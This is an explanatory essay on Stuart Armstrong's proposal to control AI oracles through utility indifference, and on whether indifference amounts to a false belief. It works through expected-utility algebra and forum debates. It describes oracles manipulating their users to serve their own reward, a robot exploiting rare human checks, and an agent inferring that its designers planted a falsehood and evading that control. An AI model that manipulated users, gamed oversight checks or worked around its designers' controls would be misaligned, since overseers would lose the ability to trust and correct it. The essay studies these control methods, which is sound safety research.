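# Whether making an agent indifferent to some possible worlds is the same as giving it a false belief

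## The proposal and the objection to it

In decision theory, an agent's choice depends on how likely it thinks the possible outcomes are and how much it values each one, so changing either can change what it chooses. In the mid-2010s Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed controlling AI systems through their values, by making a system indifferent to everything that happens in certain situations. Such a system acts as if those situations could never arise, but Armstrong maintained that it holds no false belief about them. Some readers of LessWrong, the online forum where Armstrong posted the idea, doubted this. They asked what use there is in denying that an agent believes something if it behaves in every respect as though it does.

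### Worlds, credences and an umbrella

In philosophy, a *world* is a complete way things might be, specific enough to settle every event the agent cares about. An *event* is a set of worlds. For example, "it rains today" is the set of all worlds in which it rains today. An agent seldom knows which world is actual, so it spreads its confidence over many. *Credence* is the usual word for the strength of a belief, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011). It runs from 0 (certain disbelief) to 1 (certain belief). *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* lists two rules that philosophers typically apply to credences. The first is that credences must obey the laws of probability, so the credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. The second is that they must change by *conditionalization*. For example, when the agent learns that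 the sky has clouded over, it drops the worlds with a clear sky and rescales its credences in the rest so that they again sum to 1.

*Utility* is a number that measures how good a world is by the agent's standards. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over worlds, of each world's probability times its utility if the agent performs the act. In the standard model, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents, the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

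Take a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella, with these utilities:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the walker gives rain a credence of 0.2. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6, and leaving it has 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the walker leaves it at home.

A friend who wants the walker to take the umbrella could lie about the forecast. If the lie raises the walker's credence in rain to 1, taking the umbrella scores 6 and leaving it scores 0, so the walker takes it. Or the friend could somehow persuade the walker to stop caring what happens on dry days, so that every dry world is worth 5 with or without an umbrella. The credence in rain stays at 0.2. Taking the umbrella now scores 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2 and leaving it scores 4, so the walker again takes it. The dry worlds add the same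 amount to both scores, so the scores differ only by the rainy-day difference multiplied by 0.2, and multiplying by a positive number cannot change which act scores higher.

The walker now has a *restricted utility*, a utility function that is constant outside a chosen set of worlds. Saying that an agent "does not care" about a world means only that its utility there is the same whatever it does.

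A neighbour who sees the walker carrying an umbrella under a blue sky, and assumes the walker has ordinary tastes, will conclude that the walker expects rain. From one such morning, the neighbour can infer only that the walker's credence in rain is above 1/4, the point at which taking the umbrella and leaving it have equal expected utility. But if the walker keeps taking the umbrella however heavy and awkward it becomes, the neighbour's estimate of that credence will approach 1. This estimate is the *effective probability*, the probability an observer would ascribe to an agent from its choices, assuming nobody has changed its utility.

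### An oracle that acts as if nobody will read its answers

Armstrong was concerned with *oracles*, AI systems whose only action is to answer questions. Restricting a powerful system to answering questions may not make it safe, because its answers affect the world through the people who read them. An oracle whose utility depends on those effects has a reason to choose its answers for their effects. One reader of Armstrong's posts gave the example of an oracle that manipulates its users into asking simpler questions so that it can answer more of them. An oracle's utility might depend on the effects of its answers because its designers meant to reward only accuracy but specified the reward incorrectly, or because the system has since altered itself.

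The remedy, which Armstrong recommended in June 2015 as a default precaution for oracle designs, stops an answer's effect on readers from influencing which answer the oracle chooses. The answer passes through a channel where a random process has a very small chance of erasing it before anyone reads it. The designers leave the oracle's utility unchanged in worlds where this erasure, X, happens and make it constant in all other worlds. The worlds in which people read the answer therefore add the same amount to the value of every possible answer. Only the worlds of X can make the oracle prefer one answer to another, and in those worlds there is no reader to manipulate. The oracle can still be rewarded for accuracy if some mechanism can score the answer without a human reader. Because erasure is so rare, people still read almost every answer.

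The engineers can make the chance of erasure as small as they like, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison, like the walker's 0.2. It only has to be above zero, and the oracle must be unable to change it.

The design relies on chance to erase the message because an agent that assumes nobody will read its answer needs some explanation for that, and many of the possible explanations are strange, such as the users having died or the builders never having wanted answers. Armstrong described the requirement in *JFK was not assassinated: prior probability zero events*, a post from about 2016. Let X be the erasure, B any event before it and A any event after it. The probability of B given X, P(B | X), should be roughly equal to P(B), so that assuming the erasure happened barely changes what the oracle believes about the past. P(A | X) may differ from P(A), since a world in which the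 message was erased will go on differently. A noisy wire, a quantum event or a chaotic process would serve. The randomness need not be fundamental, as long as the oracle cannot predict the outcome. Armstrong conceded that the idea fails if the oracle finds a connection between the erasure and earlier events.

It does not suit every oracle, either. If the designers measure accuracy by how readers react, they have nothing to measure in worlds without readers. For one such case, Armstrong suggested a weaker version in which the first reader is isolated and the oracle acts as if a nuclear bomb will go off before that person can talk to anyone else. Another commenter noticed that the method can also make forecasts less accurate. If traders have come to rely on an oracle, and it predicts the stock market as if its answers had suddenly stopped arriving, it will describe a market in shock. The more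 useful the oracle has been, the less accurate such forecasts will be.

### Indifference or false belief

Armstrong could have aimed for the same behaviour more directly by giving the oracle a credence of 1 in the erasure. In a 2015 post, *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong argued against this on the grounds that false beliefs are dangerous in an AI system, partly because they may not be stable.

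A reader of an earlier post, *AI caught by a module that counterfactually doesn’t exist*, had already asked whether *utility indifference*, Armstrong's name for the technique, differs from false belief at all. The reader pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which lets economists represent consistent preferences as the pursuit of expected utility, deals only in expected value and does not distinguish a high probability from a large value. One reply was that false beliefs might spread to other beliefs and produce contradictions, such as an agent certain of A and certain of B but less than certain of both together. According to a further comment, the two kinds of agent still act the same way, because one that believes an event impossible will explain away proof of it as faulty perception, while an indifferent one, faced with the same proof, will act on the tiny chance that its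 perception is faulty.

A note at the head of that earlier post explains that any talk of the AI "believing" something false is colloquial and stands for utility indifference. In June 2015, a reader worried that an incorrect belief might make an oracle less accurate in other areas. Armstrong replied that the oracle has no inaccurate beliefs and that the phrase had always been "act as if it believed", never "believed". The posts did not always keep to that wording, and even the later *JFK was not assassinated* includes the words "we wanted the Oracle to believe the message wouldn't be read".

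The careful phrase also caused confusion. One reader took it to describe a mind that believes one thing and acts on another, and remarked that such people tend to end up in psychiatric wards. Another replied that the condition is common outside them, since many Christians expect eternal bliss after death and still treat death as a tragedy. But the design does not separate action from belief. Taking the umbrella is rational for the walker who does not care about dry days, given that indifference and a credence of 0.2. Armstrong's oracle also acts on its beliefs and values in the ordinary way, and only its values are strange.

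The sharpest exchange came around 2016, when V_V, a LessWrong user, wrote four critical comments under the JFK post. V_V first argued that a planted belief might fail because a clever enough oracle would reason that nobody builds an oracle without wanting to read its messages. It might then infer that its builders had planted a falsehood in it, and so hold the belief formally while behaving as if it did not. Armstrong did not dispute that false beliefs are unreliable, but the two disagreed about whether the erased-message oracle has one. V_V thought it did, and concluded: "You can't obtain reliable control by planting false beliefs in your agent."

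Armstrong answered that the scheme does not plant a false belief. The AI gains utility only in worlds where the random event happens. It is fully aware that in most worlds people read its message, and "it just doesn't care about those worlds". V_V still disagreed, arguing that the designers make the AI think the event has a very different probability from its real one, so they are planting a false belief.

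Taken literally, that reply misdescribes the design, which does not change the oracle's credence in X. The reply works only if we can infer an agent's beliefs from its behavior, and V_V did not argue that we can.

A third commenter understood the proposal as making the AI indifferent to the worlds where the event does not happen, without deceiving it about how common the event is. In this commenter's view, the change has very nearly the same effect as making the AI think the event is common, but "arguably" involves no false belief. The commenter said "arguably" because an AI changed in this way will tend to plan as if the event will happen, and to answer yes when asked whether it thinks so, and perhaps there is no useful distinction between making something behave exactly as if it believed X and making it believe X.

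The remark about answering matters most for an oracle, because answering is the only thing an oracle does. If someone asks Armstrong's oracle whether the random process will erase its reply, it will say yes, even if its credence in the erasure is one in a billion. It is rewarded for accuracy only in the worlds where the reply is erased, and in those worlds the accurate answer is yes. Its behaviour on this question would therefore show no sign of the awareness that Armstrong ascribed to it. Anyone who wanted to confirm that awareness would have to look inside the system.

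Another argument in the thread does not depend on how anyone uses the word "belief". Suppose that believing X would lead the AI to infer Y, for example that the users have some hidden way of recovering an erased message, and that inferring Y would lead it to do Z. If the change of utility makes the AI behave exactly as if it believed X, then it will behave as if it had inferred Y and do Z, whatever its "nominal beliefs" may be. Armstrong first answered "Not quite", but by the end accepted that the oracle would act this way once it saw signs that somebody had read its message. Armstrong stressed that until then it would behave as its designers want, and that they could switch it off first. The two agreed on what the oracle would do by setting aside the question of what it believes.

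Commenters on *Utility vs Probability* pressed Armstrong on whether changing an agent's utility and changing its beliefs ever produce different behaviour. If they never do, one commenter argued, it is very unlikely that one is safe and the other dangerous, and at best Armstrong was obscuring the problem. Armstrong admitted preferring the change in utility because all the suggestions for false beliefs seemed to fail and "this felt safer". On reflection, Armstrong offered a better reason, which was that changing one probability requires adjusting all the others connected with it, while changing utility leaves them consistent automatically. But Armstrong granted that altering the *prior*, the credences an agent starts with before any evidence, might be equivalent. The commenter replied that the normal way of making X more likely, multiplying the probability of every world in X by the same factor,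 has exactly the effect of Armstrong's change in utility. Another commenter asked when a change in beliefs can replace a change in utility, and when the reverse is possible.

The other question is whether two agents that would make every choice alike still differ if one is certain that its message will vanish and the other cares only about the worlds in which it does. One reader of the post recalled a lesson from Bernardo and Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory*, that probability and utility form a single whole and any division between them is arbitrary. Another saw a danger in treating probability and utility as interchangeable, since people could then describe an agent with different values as merely mistaken, and "correct" it. That worry makes sense only if being mistaken is different from having other values.

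## How scaling utility reproduces a change in probability

Armstrong's oracle is the extreme case of a more general method. *Utility vs Probability* begins with the milder aim of making an AI act as if an event X had twice the odds the AI gives it. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. If the AI cannot affect whether X happens, doubling its utility in every world where X happens changes its choices exactly as doubling the odds would.

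### Doubling the odds and doubling the utility

Write ¬X for the event that X does not happen. The expected utility of an act A then splits into two parts:

EU(A) = P(X) × u(A | X) + P(¬X) × u(A | ¬X)

Here u(A | X) is the average utility of the worlds in X if the agent does A, each world counting in proportion to its probability. To compare A with another act B, subtract one expected utility from the other:

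EU(A) − EU(B) = P(X) × a + P(¬X) × b

Here a is how much better A is than B if X happens, and b is how much better it is if X does not happen. The agent chooses A when the total is positive. This step already uses the assumption that the agent cannot affect X, because otherwise P(X) would differ between the two acts and the terms would not combine.

Now double the odds. This means multiplying P(X) by 2 and leaving P(¬X) alone, but the results add up to more than 1, so both have to be divided by their total, 2P(X) + P(¬X), which Armstrong labels Ω. The advantage of A over B becomes:

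[2P(X) × a + P(¬X) × b] / Ω

Alternatively, leave the probabilities as they are and double the utility of every world in X. Both u(A | X) and u(B | X) double, so the difference between them goes from a to 2a, and the advantage of A is:

P(X) × 2a + P(¬X) × b

This is the expression in square brackets above. The two results differ only by the factor Ω, which is positive and does not depend on the acts, so if one result favours A, the other does too.

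Suppose P(X) = 0.2. Act A has utility 10 if X happens and 0 otherwise, while act B has utility 0 if X happens and 4 otherwise. Doubling the odds of X from 1:4 to 1:2 raises its probability to 1/3.

| | Act A | Act B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | B |
| Odds of X doubled | 1/3 × 10 = 3.33 | 2/3 × 4 = 2.67 | A |
| Utility in X doubled | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | A |

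Either change makes the agent switch from B to A. A wins by 0.67 in the second row and by 0.8 in the third, which is larger by a factor of Ω = 2 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.2. When a reader suspected that the trick would fail with more than two possible acts, Armstrong replied that the definition of the new utility does not mention acts. However many acts there are, each scores 1.2 times as much in the third row as in the second, so their ranking is the same.

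Doubling a utility may look suspicious, because utility has no natural zero. Adding 100 to the value of every world changes none of an agent's choices, but it does change what doubling produces. Add 100 to both payoffs in X, and A pays 110 there and B pays 100. Doubled, these become 220 and 200. A's lead in X is 20, exactly as it was when the payoffs were 20 and 0. Only the spread between acts matters, and the spread doubles wherever the zero lies. (For an agent that could make X more or less likely, the position of the zero would matter a great deal.)

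The designers can use multipliers other than 2. To make an agent with a credence of 0.2 in X act as if X had probability 0.9, they must raise the odds from 1/4 to 9, so they multiply its utility in X by 36. For 0.99 they multiply it by 396. No finite multiplier makes the agent act as if X were certain. But Armstrong pointed out that halving utility outside X has the same effect as doubling it inside X, because the two resulting utility functions differ only in scale. The designers can therefore multiply utility in ¬X by 1/36 or 1/396 instead, or by 0, which makes the agent act as if X were certain. Its utility is then the restricted utility of the erased-message oracle. In the example, A now scores 2 and B scores 0, while an agent that was certain of X would give them 10 and 0.

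### Effective disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, work out the zero case for agents that act over many steps and learn as they go. They start from the opposite side, with an event Z that the agent should ignore, and call behaving as if Z could never happen *effective disbelief*. For the oracle, Z would be somebody reading the answer.

In their example, one agent is certain that a coin will land tails. It will stake £1,000 to win a penny on tails because it sees no risk of losing. A second agent thinks the coin is fair, but it gets the same reward on heads whatever it has done. It also takes the bet, because losing the stake on heads doesn't change its reward, and on tails it gains a penny. The first agent values the bet at a penny and the second at half a penny. Both would accept at any odds, and neither would pay anything for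 a ticket that wins on heads.

The proof extends this to whole courses of action. A *history* is the full sequence of what the agent observes and does, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's next action given the history so far. Let R(h) be the reward for a complete history h, and let Z(h) be 1 if Z happened in h and 0 otherwise. Let z be the probability of Z given the history so far. Armstrong and O'Rourke call Z *unriggable* if, at every point in the history, z is the same under every policy.

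An agent that disbelieves in Z throws out the histories in which Z happens and rescales the rest by dividing by 1 − z. Its expected reward from a policy π is:

D(π) = [sum over h of R(h) × (1 − Z(h)) × P(h | π)] / (1 − z)

The other agent keeps its probabilities and has a different reward:

R′(h) = c × Z(h) + (1 − Z(h)) × R(h)

This pays the constant c if Z happens and the old reward if it does not. The first term contributes c × z to the agent's expected reward. The second contributes the sum in square brackets above, which equals (1 − z) × D(π). In total the agent expects:

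c × z + (1 − z) × D(π)

If Z is unriggable, no policy can change z, so c × z is a fixed amount and 1 − z is a fixed multiplier. The best policy for the disbelieving agent is therefore also best for the indifferent one. The exception is a history that has already established that Z happened. In that case 1 − z is zero, so the disbelieving agent has no histories left to rescale, and the indifferent agent gets c whatever it does.

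Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true probabilities. If its estimates differ, the designers have to apply the method to the agent's estimates, so Z must be unriggable according to those estimates.

The paper applies the method to a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of those who arrive are old enough, and judging by looks gives the right answer two times in three. The robot gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one and each time it asks for identification. One time in a hundred, a human checks the person's age, corrects any mistake with the wristband and takes 1 from the robot's reward for the mistake. These checks are too rare to deter the robot, which earns an average of 0.99 per person by giving everybody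 a wristband, compared with about 0.50 by giving them only to people who look old enough.

The designers could make the robot believe that a human checks everyone. Or they could let it go on believing that checks are rare, and set its reward to zero for every person nobody checks. In either case only the checked cases count, and in those cases its expected reward is:

| | Looks old enough | Looks too young |
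|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Give none | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for identification | −1/3 | −2/3 |

The robot now gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, though humans still check just one person in a hundred. Multiplying the values in the table by 0.01 gives the indifferent robot's actual expected rewards and doesn't change the order of the options.

In the oracle's case, c is zero. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) calls the design a *counterfactual oracle*. In this design, the oracle is shut down before anyone reads an answer that was not erased. An automatic process scores the erased answers with a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its honest estimate. Suppose the question is a share's price tomorrow and the penalty is the squared error. If the oracle gives a price of 100 a probability of 0.7 and a price of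 200 a probability of 0.3 in the worlds where its answer is erased, its best answer is the average, 130, however small the chance of erasure.

### Keeping the other probabilities consistent

Armstrong's considered reason for changing utility rather than a probability was that it keeps the agent's credences consistent with one another. Suppose the walker with the umbrella also wonders whether the bus will be late, which is likelier in rain:

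| World | Credence | Rainy worlds doubled | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, bus late | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Rain, bus on time | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| Dry, bus late | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.167 |
| Dry, bus on time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The walker's credence is 0.2 in rain and 0.35 in a late bus. If someone raises the credence in rain to 1 and changes nothing else, the walker still gives 0.35 to a late bus and 0.15 to "rain and a late bus". If rain is certain, those last two credences have to be equal, so the walker's credences now have the kind of inconsistency Armstrong had in mind.

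The commenter replied by multiplying the weight of every rainy world by the same factor, as in the last two columns. The credence in rain rises from 0.2 to 1/3, and the credence in a late bus rises from 0.35 to about 0.42. These credences are consistent, and the chance of a late bus given rain is still 3/4. The commenter noted that ordinary evidence of rain has the same effect. For example, a forecast twice as likely on rainy days as on dry ones would move the walker's credences to these values.

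Doubling the walker's utility on rainy days has the same side effect on the bus. A bet that pays 1 if the bus is late is worth 2 × 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.5 to the walker, and a bet that pays 1 if it is on time is worth 2 × 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.7. A credence of 0.42 in a late bus would produce the same ratio of 5 to 7. So the walker's credences stay the same, but the effective probability of a late bus changes by as much as the credence would have changed. Either scaling utility or changing credences can provide the consistency that Armstrong valued.

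Armstrong still worried that a designer who changes a probability has many choices to make, for example about the correlations between events, while a designer who changes utility has none. There are indeed many consistent ways to raise the probability of rain. All the extra credence could go to the world where the bus is on time, for instance. Doubling utility corresponds to only one of these changes, the one that keeps the proportions among rainy worlds the same. Armstrong suggested this too, saying that changing utility seems equivalent to finding a *Bayes factor* for the event, which is the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds. But a designer who alters credences can choose that same change.

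In practice, a reward is still easier to change than a probability. Multiplying the probability of every X-world requires access to the agent's probabilities, and no real system keeps a list of complete worlds. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, an online post about the same interchange in everyday decisions, argues against deliberately adopting wrong probabilities, partly because changing one probability in a limited model of the world changes others. For Armstrong and O'Rourke, one advantage of indifference methods is that designers can apply them to a reward too complicated for any human to understand fully. That is a good engineering reason to change utility, and it would still hold if the result did amount to a false belief.

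### When one change can replace the other

The same post gives an example of two wealthy donors, April and Autumn, who both fund a malaria charity at first. They think that research on AI alignment has a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The expected value of the research is then 100,000 lives, less than the charity achieves. Then April comes to think that the chance is 10%. Autumn keeps the old estimate but is persuaded to care about distant generations, and now counts success as worth 100 trillion lives. Both now put the expected value of the research at a billion lives and switch to funding it. According to the post, nobody could tell from their behaviour which donor had changed beliefs and which had changed values.

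That claim is true of the grant but not of behaviour in general. A wager that saves 1,000 people from malaria if the research would work is worth 100 lives to April and a hundredth of a life to Autumn. They value it differently because Autumn has raised the value of only one outcome, whereas Armstrong's method raises the value of everything that happens in the worlds of X, including saving people from malaria.

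A commenter on Armstrong's idea, who had been writing up something similar, worked out more exactly when scaling utility can replace a change in probability. In this version, utility depends only on outcomes, such as winning or losing, so an event like X matters to the agent only through the outcomes it leads to. There are n worlds, m outcomes and two acts. For each world i, let p_i be the agent's credence in it and let d_i be the first act's utility minus the second's in that world. The agent chooses the first act when the products p_i × d_i add up to more than zero. New evidence multiplies each product by the probability of that evidence in world i, so the list of products determines what the agent will do after any observation.

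Suppose the designers want a second agent, with credences q_i, to behave like the first. They need to find a utility function under which the first act beats the second in world i by:

d_i × p_i / q_i

If the first agent assigns a world zero probability, the formula gives zero, so the second agent must be indifferent between the acts there, which is effective disbelief. If the second agent assigns the world zero probability, the formula divides by zero. An agent certain that X will not happen therefore cannot copy one that gives X a chance and is not indifferent between the acts there, because no utility, however large, affects expected utility in a world with zero probability.

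The designers also need a utility function that produces the required differences. Let M be a table with a row for each world and a column for each outcome. Each entry is the probability of that outcome in that world under the first act minus its probability under the second. Multiplying M by the list of utilities gives the differences d_i. The commenter concluded that the exchange works when M is *right-invertible*, meaning that some matrix N makes MN the identity matrix, and expected this to hold in most practical cases because there will be more worlds than outcomes.

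Right-invertibility does guarantee a solution for any list of differences, but the expectation has the dimensions backwards. Each world supplies an equation and each outcome supplies an unknown utility, so if worlds outnumber outcomes, there are too many equations for M to be right-invertible. Outcomes must outnumber worlds by at least one, because adding the same constant to every utility changes nothing, which leaves one fewer unknown to adjust. The constant has no effect because each act's outcome probabilities add up to 1, so every row of M adds up to zero. The commenter also said the condition requires the rows of M to span the space of outcomes, but that would make M left-invertible, which is impossible when every row adds up to zero. Without right-invertibility, a particular exchange may still be possible but isn't guaranteed.

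A coin bet shows how the exchange fails. There are two worlds, heads and tails, and two outcomes, winning and losing. An agent with credence 1/2 in heads must bet on one side, and the prize is the same for both. If winning is worth w and losing is worth l, each bet has an expected utility of (w + l)/2. Changing w or l affects both bets equally, so no choice of values makes the agent prefer heads. An agent with credence 2/3 in heads would prefer heads whenever w is greater than l.

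The problem is solved by adding a third outcome, so that the agent distinguishes winning on heads from winning on tails. Suppose that, relative to losing, it values winning on heads twice as much as winning on tails. It then bets on heads, just as if its credence in heads were 2/3. This is Armstrong's doubling, which gets around the commenter's restriction by letting utility depend on the world as well as on the prize. Economists call such utility *state-dependent*, and *The shape of incomplete preferences* observes that its scale factors have "exactly the same effects as beliefs". *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) gives the general rule for two states: any credence strictly between 0 and 1 fits the agent's preferences if its utility in each state is rescaled to compensate.

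The reverse is harder, because many changes of utility have no matching change of belief. Suppose act A yields 10 units of utility if X happens and 5 otherwise, while act B yields 4 if X happens and 1 otherwise. An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses A whatever its credence in X. If its utilities are negated, it chooses B, which no credence in X would make the original agent do. A credence multiplies the difference in utility between two acts in a world by a number that is never negative, so it can change how much the difference counts, or remove it, but cannot turn an advantage into a disadvantage. As the commenter puts it, if the best act in some world differs under the old and new utilities, a change of belief can reproduce the new choices only if the agent already gave that world no credence.

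This bears on a reader's fear that people would describe an agent with different values as merely mistaken and then "correct" it. Armstrong answered "Not easily", because turning a maximiser of some complicated utility into a minimiser by changing its beliefs would mean "redefining the entire universe". This is close to literally true, because an agent would need false beliefs about the effects of every act to copy a minimiser in everything. For a single choice, the original agent would choose B if it believed that A and B had swapped effects. The commenter mentioned a way round the obstacle that involves worlds which look the same to the agent.

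None of these obstacles affects Armstrong's own method, which attaches utility to worlds and multiplies it by a positive number or by zero. For that method, scaling utility and changing probability are algebraically equivalent, so a critic's challenge under *Utility vs Probability* is relevant again. The critic asked Armstrong to name a case in which the two changes lead to different behaviour, and saw none, at least for beliefs about things unconnected with the agent's actions.

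Armstrong first considered the case where the multiplier approaches zero. An AI that concludes "I am in an impossible world" seemed more dangerous to him than one that concludes "I am in a world I cannot improve or worsen". The proof of effective disbelief does break down at that point, because 1 − z has reached zero. But Armstrong did not describe any difference in how the two agents would act there, and the critic asked again. The critic argued that if changing utility avoids the failures that come with false beliefs, any one of those failures should provide an example in which the agent with the false belief goes wrong and the indifferent agent does not.

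## Whether evidence or self-modification undoes the change

Armstrong gave an example around 2016, in a comment under *JFK was not assassinated*. Suppose designers want an agent to bet as if a fair coin had a 2/3 chance of landing heads. If they raise its prior for heads to 2/3, its credence will drift back towards 1/2 as it studies the coin and the physics of tossing. If they double its reward in the worlds where the coin lands heads, it will keep betting as if the probability were 2/3 "even after getting huge amounts of data". Armstrong concluded that the two methods match only when they set the probability or the utility of some event to zero. Armstrong had posted "Utility, probability and false beliefs" in November 2015, but still promised in this comment to write the difference up properly.

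### Studying the coin

In one example, an agent assigns 99% probability to the coin having a 2/3 chance of heads and 1% to the coin being fair. Its credence in heads on the next toss is 0.99 × 2/3 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.665. It then sees 50 heads in 100 tosses.

A fair coin produces any particular sequence of 100 tosses with probability (1/2)^100. The biased coin produces a particular sequence with 50 heads and 50 tails with probability (2/3)^50 × (1/3)^50. Dividing the first number by the second gives (9/8)^50, so the evidence favours a fair coin by about 361 to 1. The agent started with odds of 99 to 1 for the biased coin and now has odds of about 99 to 361. Its confidence in the bias has dropped from 99% to about 21.5%, and its credence in heads on toss 101 is about 0.536. Another 100 tosses with 50 heads and 50 tails would leave it less than 0.1% confident in the bias.

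The other agent knows from the start that the coin is fair. Its designers have doubled its utility in every world where toss 101 lands heads, so a unit won there counts as two. It will therefore stake up to 2 units on heads to win 1, and watching the earlier tosses doesn't change that limit.

| Largest stake on heads to win 1 | At the start | After 100 tosses | After 200 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
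| Agent that believes the coin is biased | 1.99 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Agent with doubled utility | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Evidence can remove a false belief while leaving a change of utility intact. An oracle could lose such a belief quickly. Suppose its designers convince it that its channel erases 99 messages in 100, when the true rate is one in a billion, and it starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the false rate. Each message it sees arrive is about 100 times more likely under the true rate, so three arrivals bring it to even odds, and after five it favours the true rate by 10,000 to 1. An oracle with a restricted utility can read the channel's entire delivery record and still write its next answer for the worlds in which that answer is erased.

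(The erosion depends on the 1% that the agent gave to a fair coin. If it had been completely certain of the bias, no number of tosses would have moved it.)

### Weighting worlds before or after the evidence

But Armstrong's two agents differ in more than method. The planted belief is about the coin, so every toss is evidence about whether it is true, while the doubled utility concerns only one toss. For a fair comparison, the designers should double the agent's probability for every world in which toss 101 lands heads and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, as the commenter on *Utility vs Probability* suggested.

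An agent reweighted in this way thinks the coin is fair and gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss except toss 101, where it gives 2/3. These beliefs are odd but consistent, and the 100 tosses don't correct them. A result of 50 heads and 50 tails is just as likely if toss 101 will land heads as if it will land tails, so the odds stay at 2 to 1. Knowing the coin's exact weight and shape wouldn't help either. This agent has a false belief, and it too bets as if the probability were 2/3 after seeing huge amounts of data about the coin.

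The reason is general. For each world w, let p(w) be the agent's original credence, let m(w) be the designers' multiplier (here 2 if toss 101 lands heads and 1 if not), and let L(w) be the probability of the new evidence in that world. Conditionalization multiplies each world's credence by L(w) and rescales. If the designers apply their multiplier first and the agent learns afterwards, or the agent learns first and they apply the multiplier afterwards, each world ends up with a weight proportional to:

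p(w) × m(w) × L(w)

The reweighted agent and the agent with doubled utility make the same choices after every possible observation. The first includes m(w) in its credences from the beginning, while the second conditionalizes without m(w) and multiplies by it when comparing acts. The timing makes no difference because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

They also agree when the evidence bears on toss 101 itself. Suppose a sensor watches that toss and reports tails, and this report is four times likelier if the coin really landed tails:

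| Odds of heads to tails | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled utility: the agent's credence | 1:1 | 1:4 |
| Doubled utility: how the agent bets | 2:1 | 1:2 |
| Reweighted belief: credence and betting | 2:1 | 1:2 |

Both agents now bet as if heads had a probability of 1/3. Armstrong's remark about huge amounts of data is therefore too strong even for the agent with doubled utility, since it holds for data about the coin but not for data about the toss.

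An agent that bet as if the probability were 2/3 after any evidence would need a different kind of change. *Jeffrey's rule*, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, sets the probability of an event to a chosen number without changing the relative probabilities of the worlds inside the event or of those outside it. If the designers set heads to 2/3 and the sensor then reports tails, the agent's probability of heads ends at 1/3. If the sensor reports first and they set the number afterwards, it ends at 2/3. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) restates the known result that applying the rule to two pieces of uncertain evidence can also give different answers in different orders. To keep the betting odds at 2 to 1 after the sensor reports tails, the designers would have to raise their utility multiplier from 2 to 8. Armstrong's method does not do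 this because its multiplier is fixed.

The commenter who had questioned Armstrong about what the oracle would infer partly accepted the coin example. The commenter agreed that changing the agent's utility is not the same as altering its prior, and called it "more like altering its posterior", meaning its credences after seeing the evidence. But the commenter said the agent's "effective inferences", the conclusions it acts as if it had reached, would still be those of an agent whose beliefs the designers had changed.

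The commenter was right about the inferences but conceded more than necessary about the prior. Altering the prior is equivalent to altering the posterior when the alteration is a fixed multiplier on whole worlds. The two differ if the designers plant an opinion about the coin, which later evidence can correct, or if they reset a probability to a fixed number. Armstrong's restriction to the case of zero arises from the same difference. No evidence can shift an agent that gives tails a probability of zero, so in that case even a crude false belief is as durable as indifference. If the designers weight whole worlds instead, the false belief matches indifference for any multiplier.

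Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof of effective disbelief already allows for evidence, since it compares the two agents after whatever history they have seen.

Designers may not be able to choose which false belief they plant. Forged reports or doctored data will probably give an agent false beliefs about coins and channels, which are what reports and data are normally about, and evidence can correct those beliefs. It is hard to give the agent a false probability for one future toss without editing its probabilities directly.

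### What each agent would pay to learn

An agent can correct a false belief about the coin only by looking at the coin, so it matters whether the agent has a reason to look. Decision theorists measure this by the *value of information*, which *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) defines as follows. Let V(p) be the expected utility of the best available act when the agent's credences are p. The value of a piece of information is the average of V over the credences the agent might have after receiving it, minus V at its present credences.

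This is never negative. Each act's expected utility is a linear function of the credences, and V is the highest of these expected utilities, so V is convex. The average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at their average, and the possible later credences average out to the present ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this result in one of their proofs about the wristband robot. They give a more intuitive reason for it, which is that getting information and then ignoring it is no worse than not getting it.

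The theorem goes back to I. J. Good in 1967. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), it requires that the agent's acts do not affect which state of the world is actual, that its choices stay consistent over time, and that its prior meets some technical conditions. An agent that is wrong about the coin can satisfy all of them. It calculates that free tosses can only help, so it will willingly collect the evidence that corrects its false belief.

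The reweighted agent and the agent whose utility is doubled must each call toss 101, and each wins 30 for a correct call and nothing otherwise. Each can first consult the sensor, which is right 80% of the time whichever way the coin lands.

| | Reweighted belief | Doubled utility |
|---|---|---|
| Call heads without the sensor | 2/3 × 30 = 20 | 1/2 × 60 = 30 |
| Follow the sensor | 0.8 × 30 = 24 | 0.8 × (1/2 × 60 + 1/2 × 30) = 36 |
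| Value of the sensor's report | 4 | 6 |

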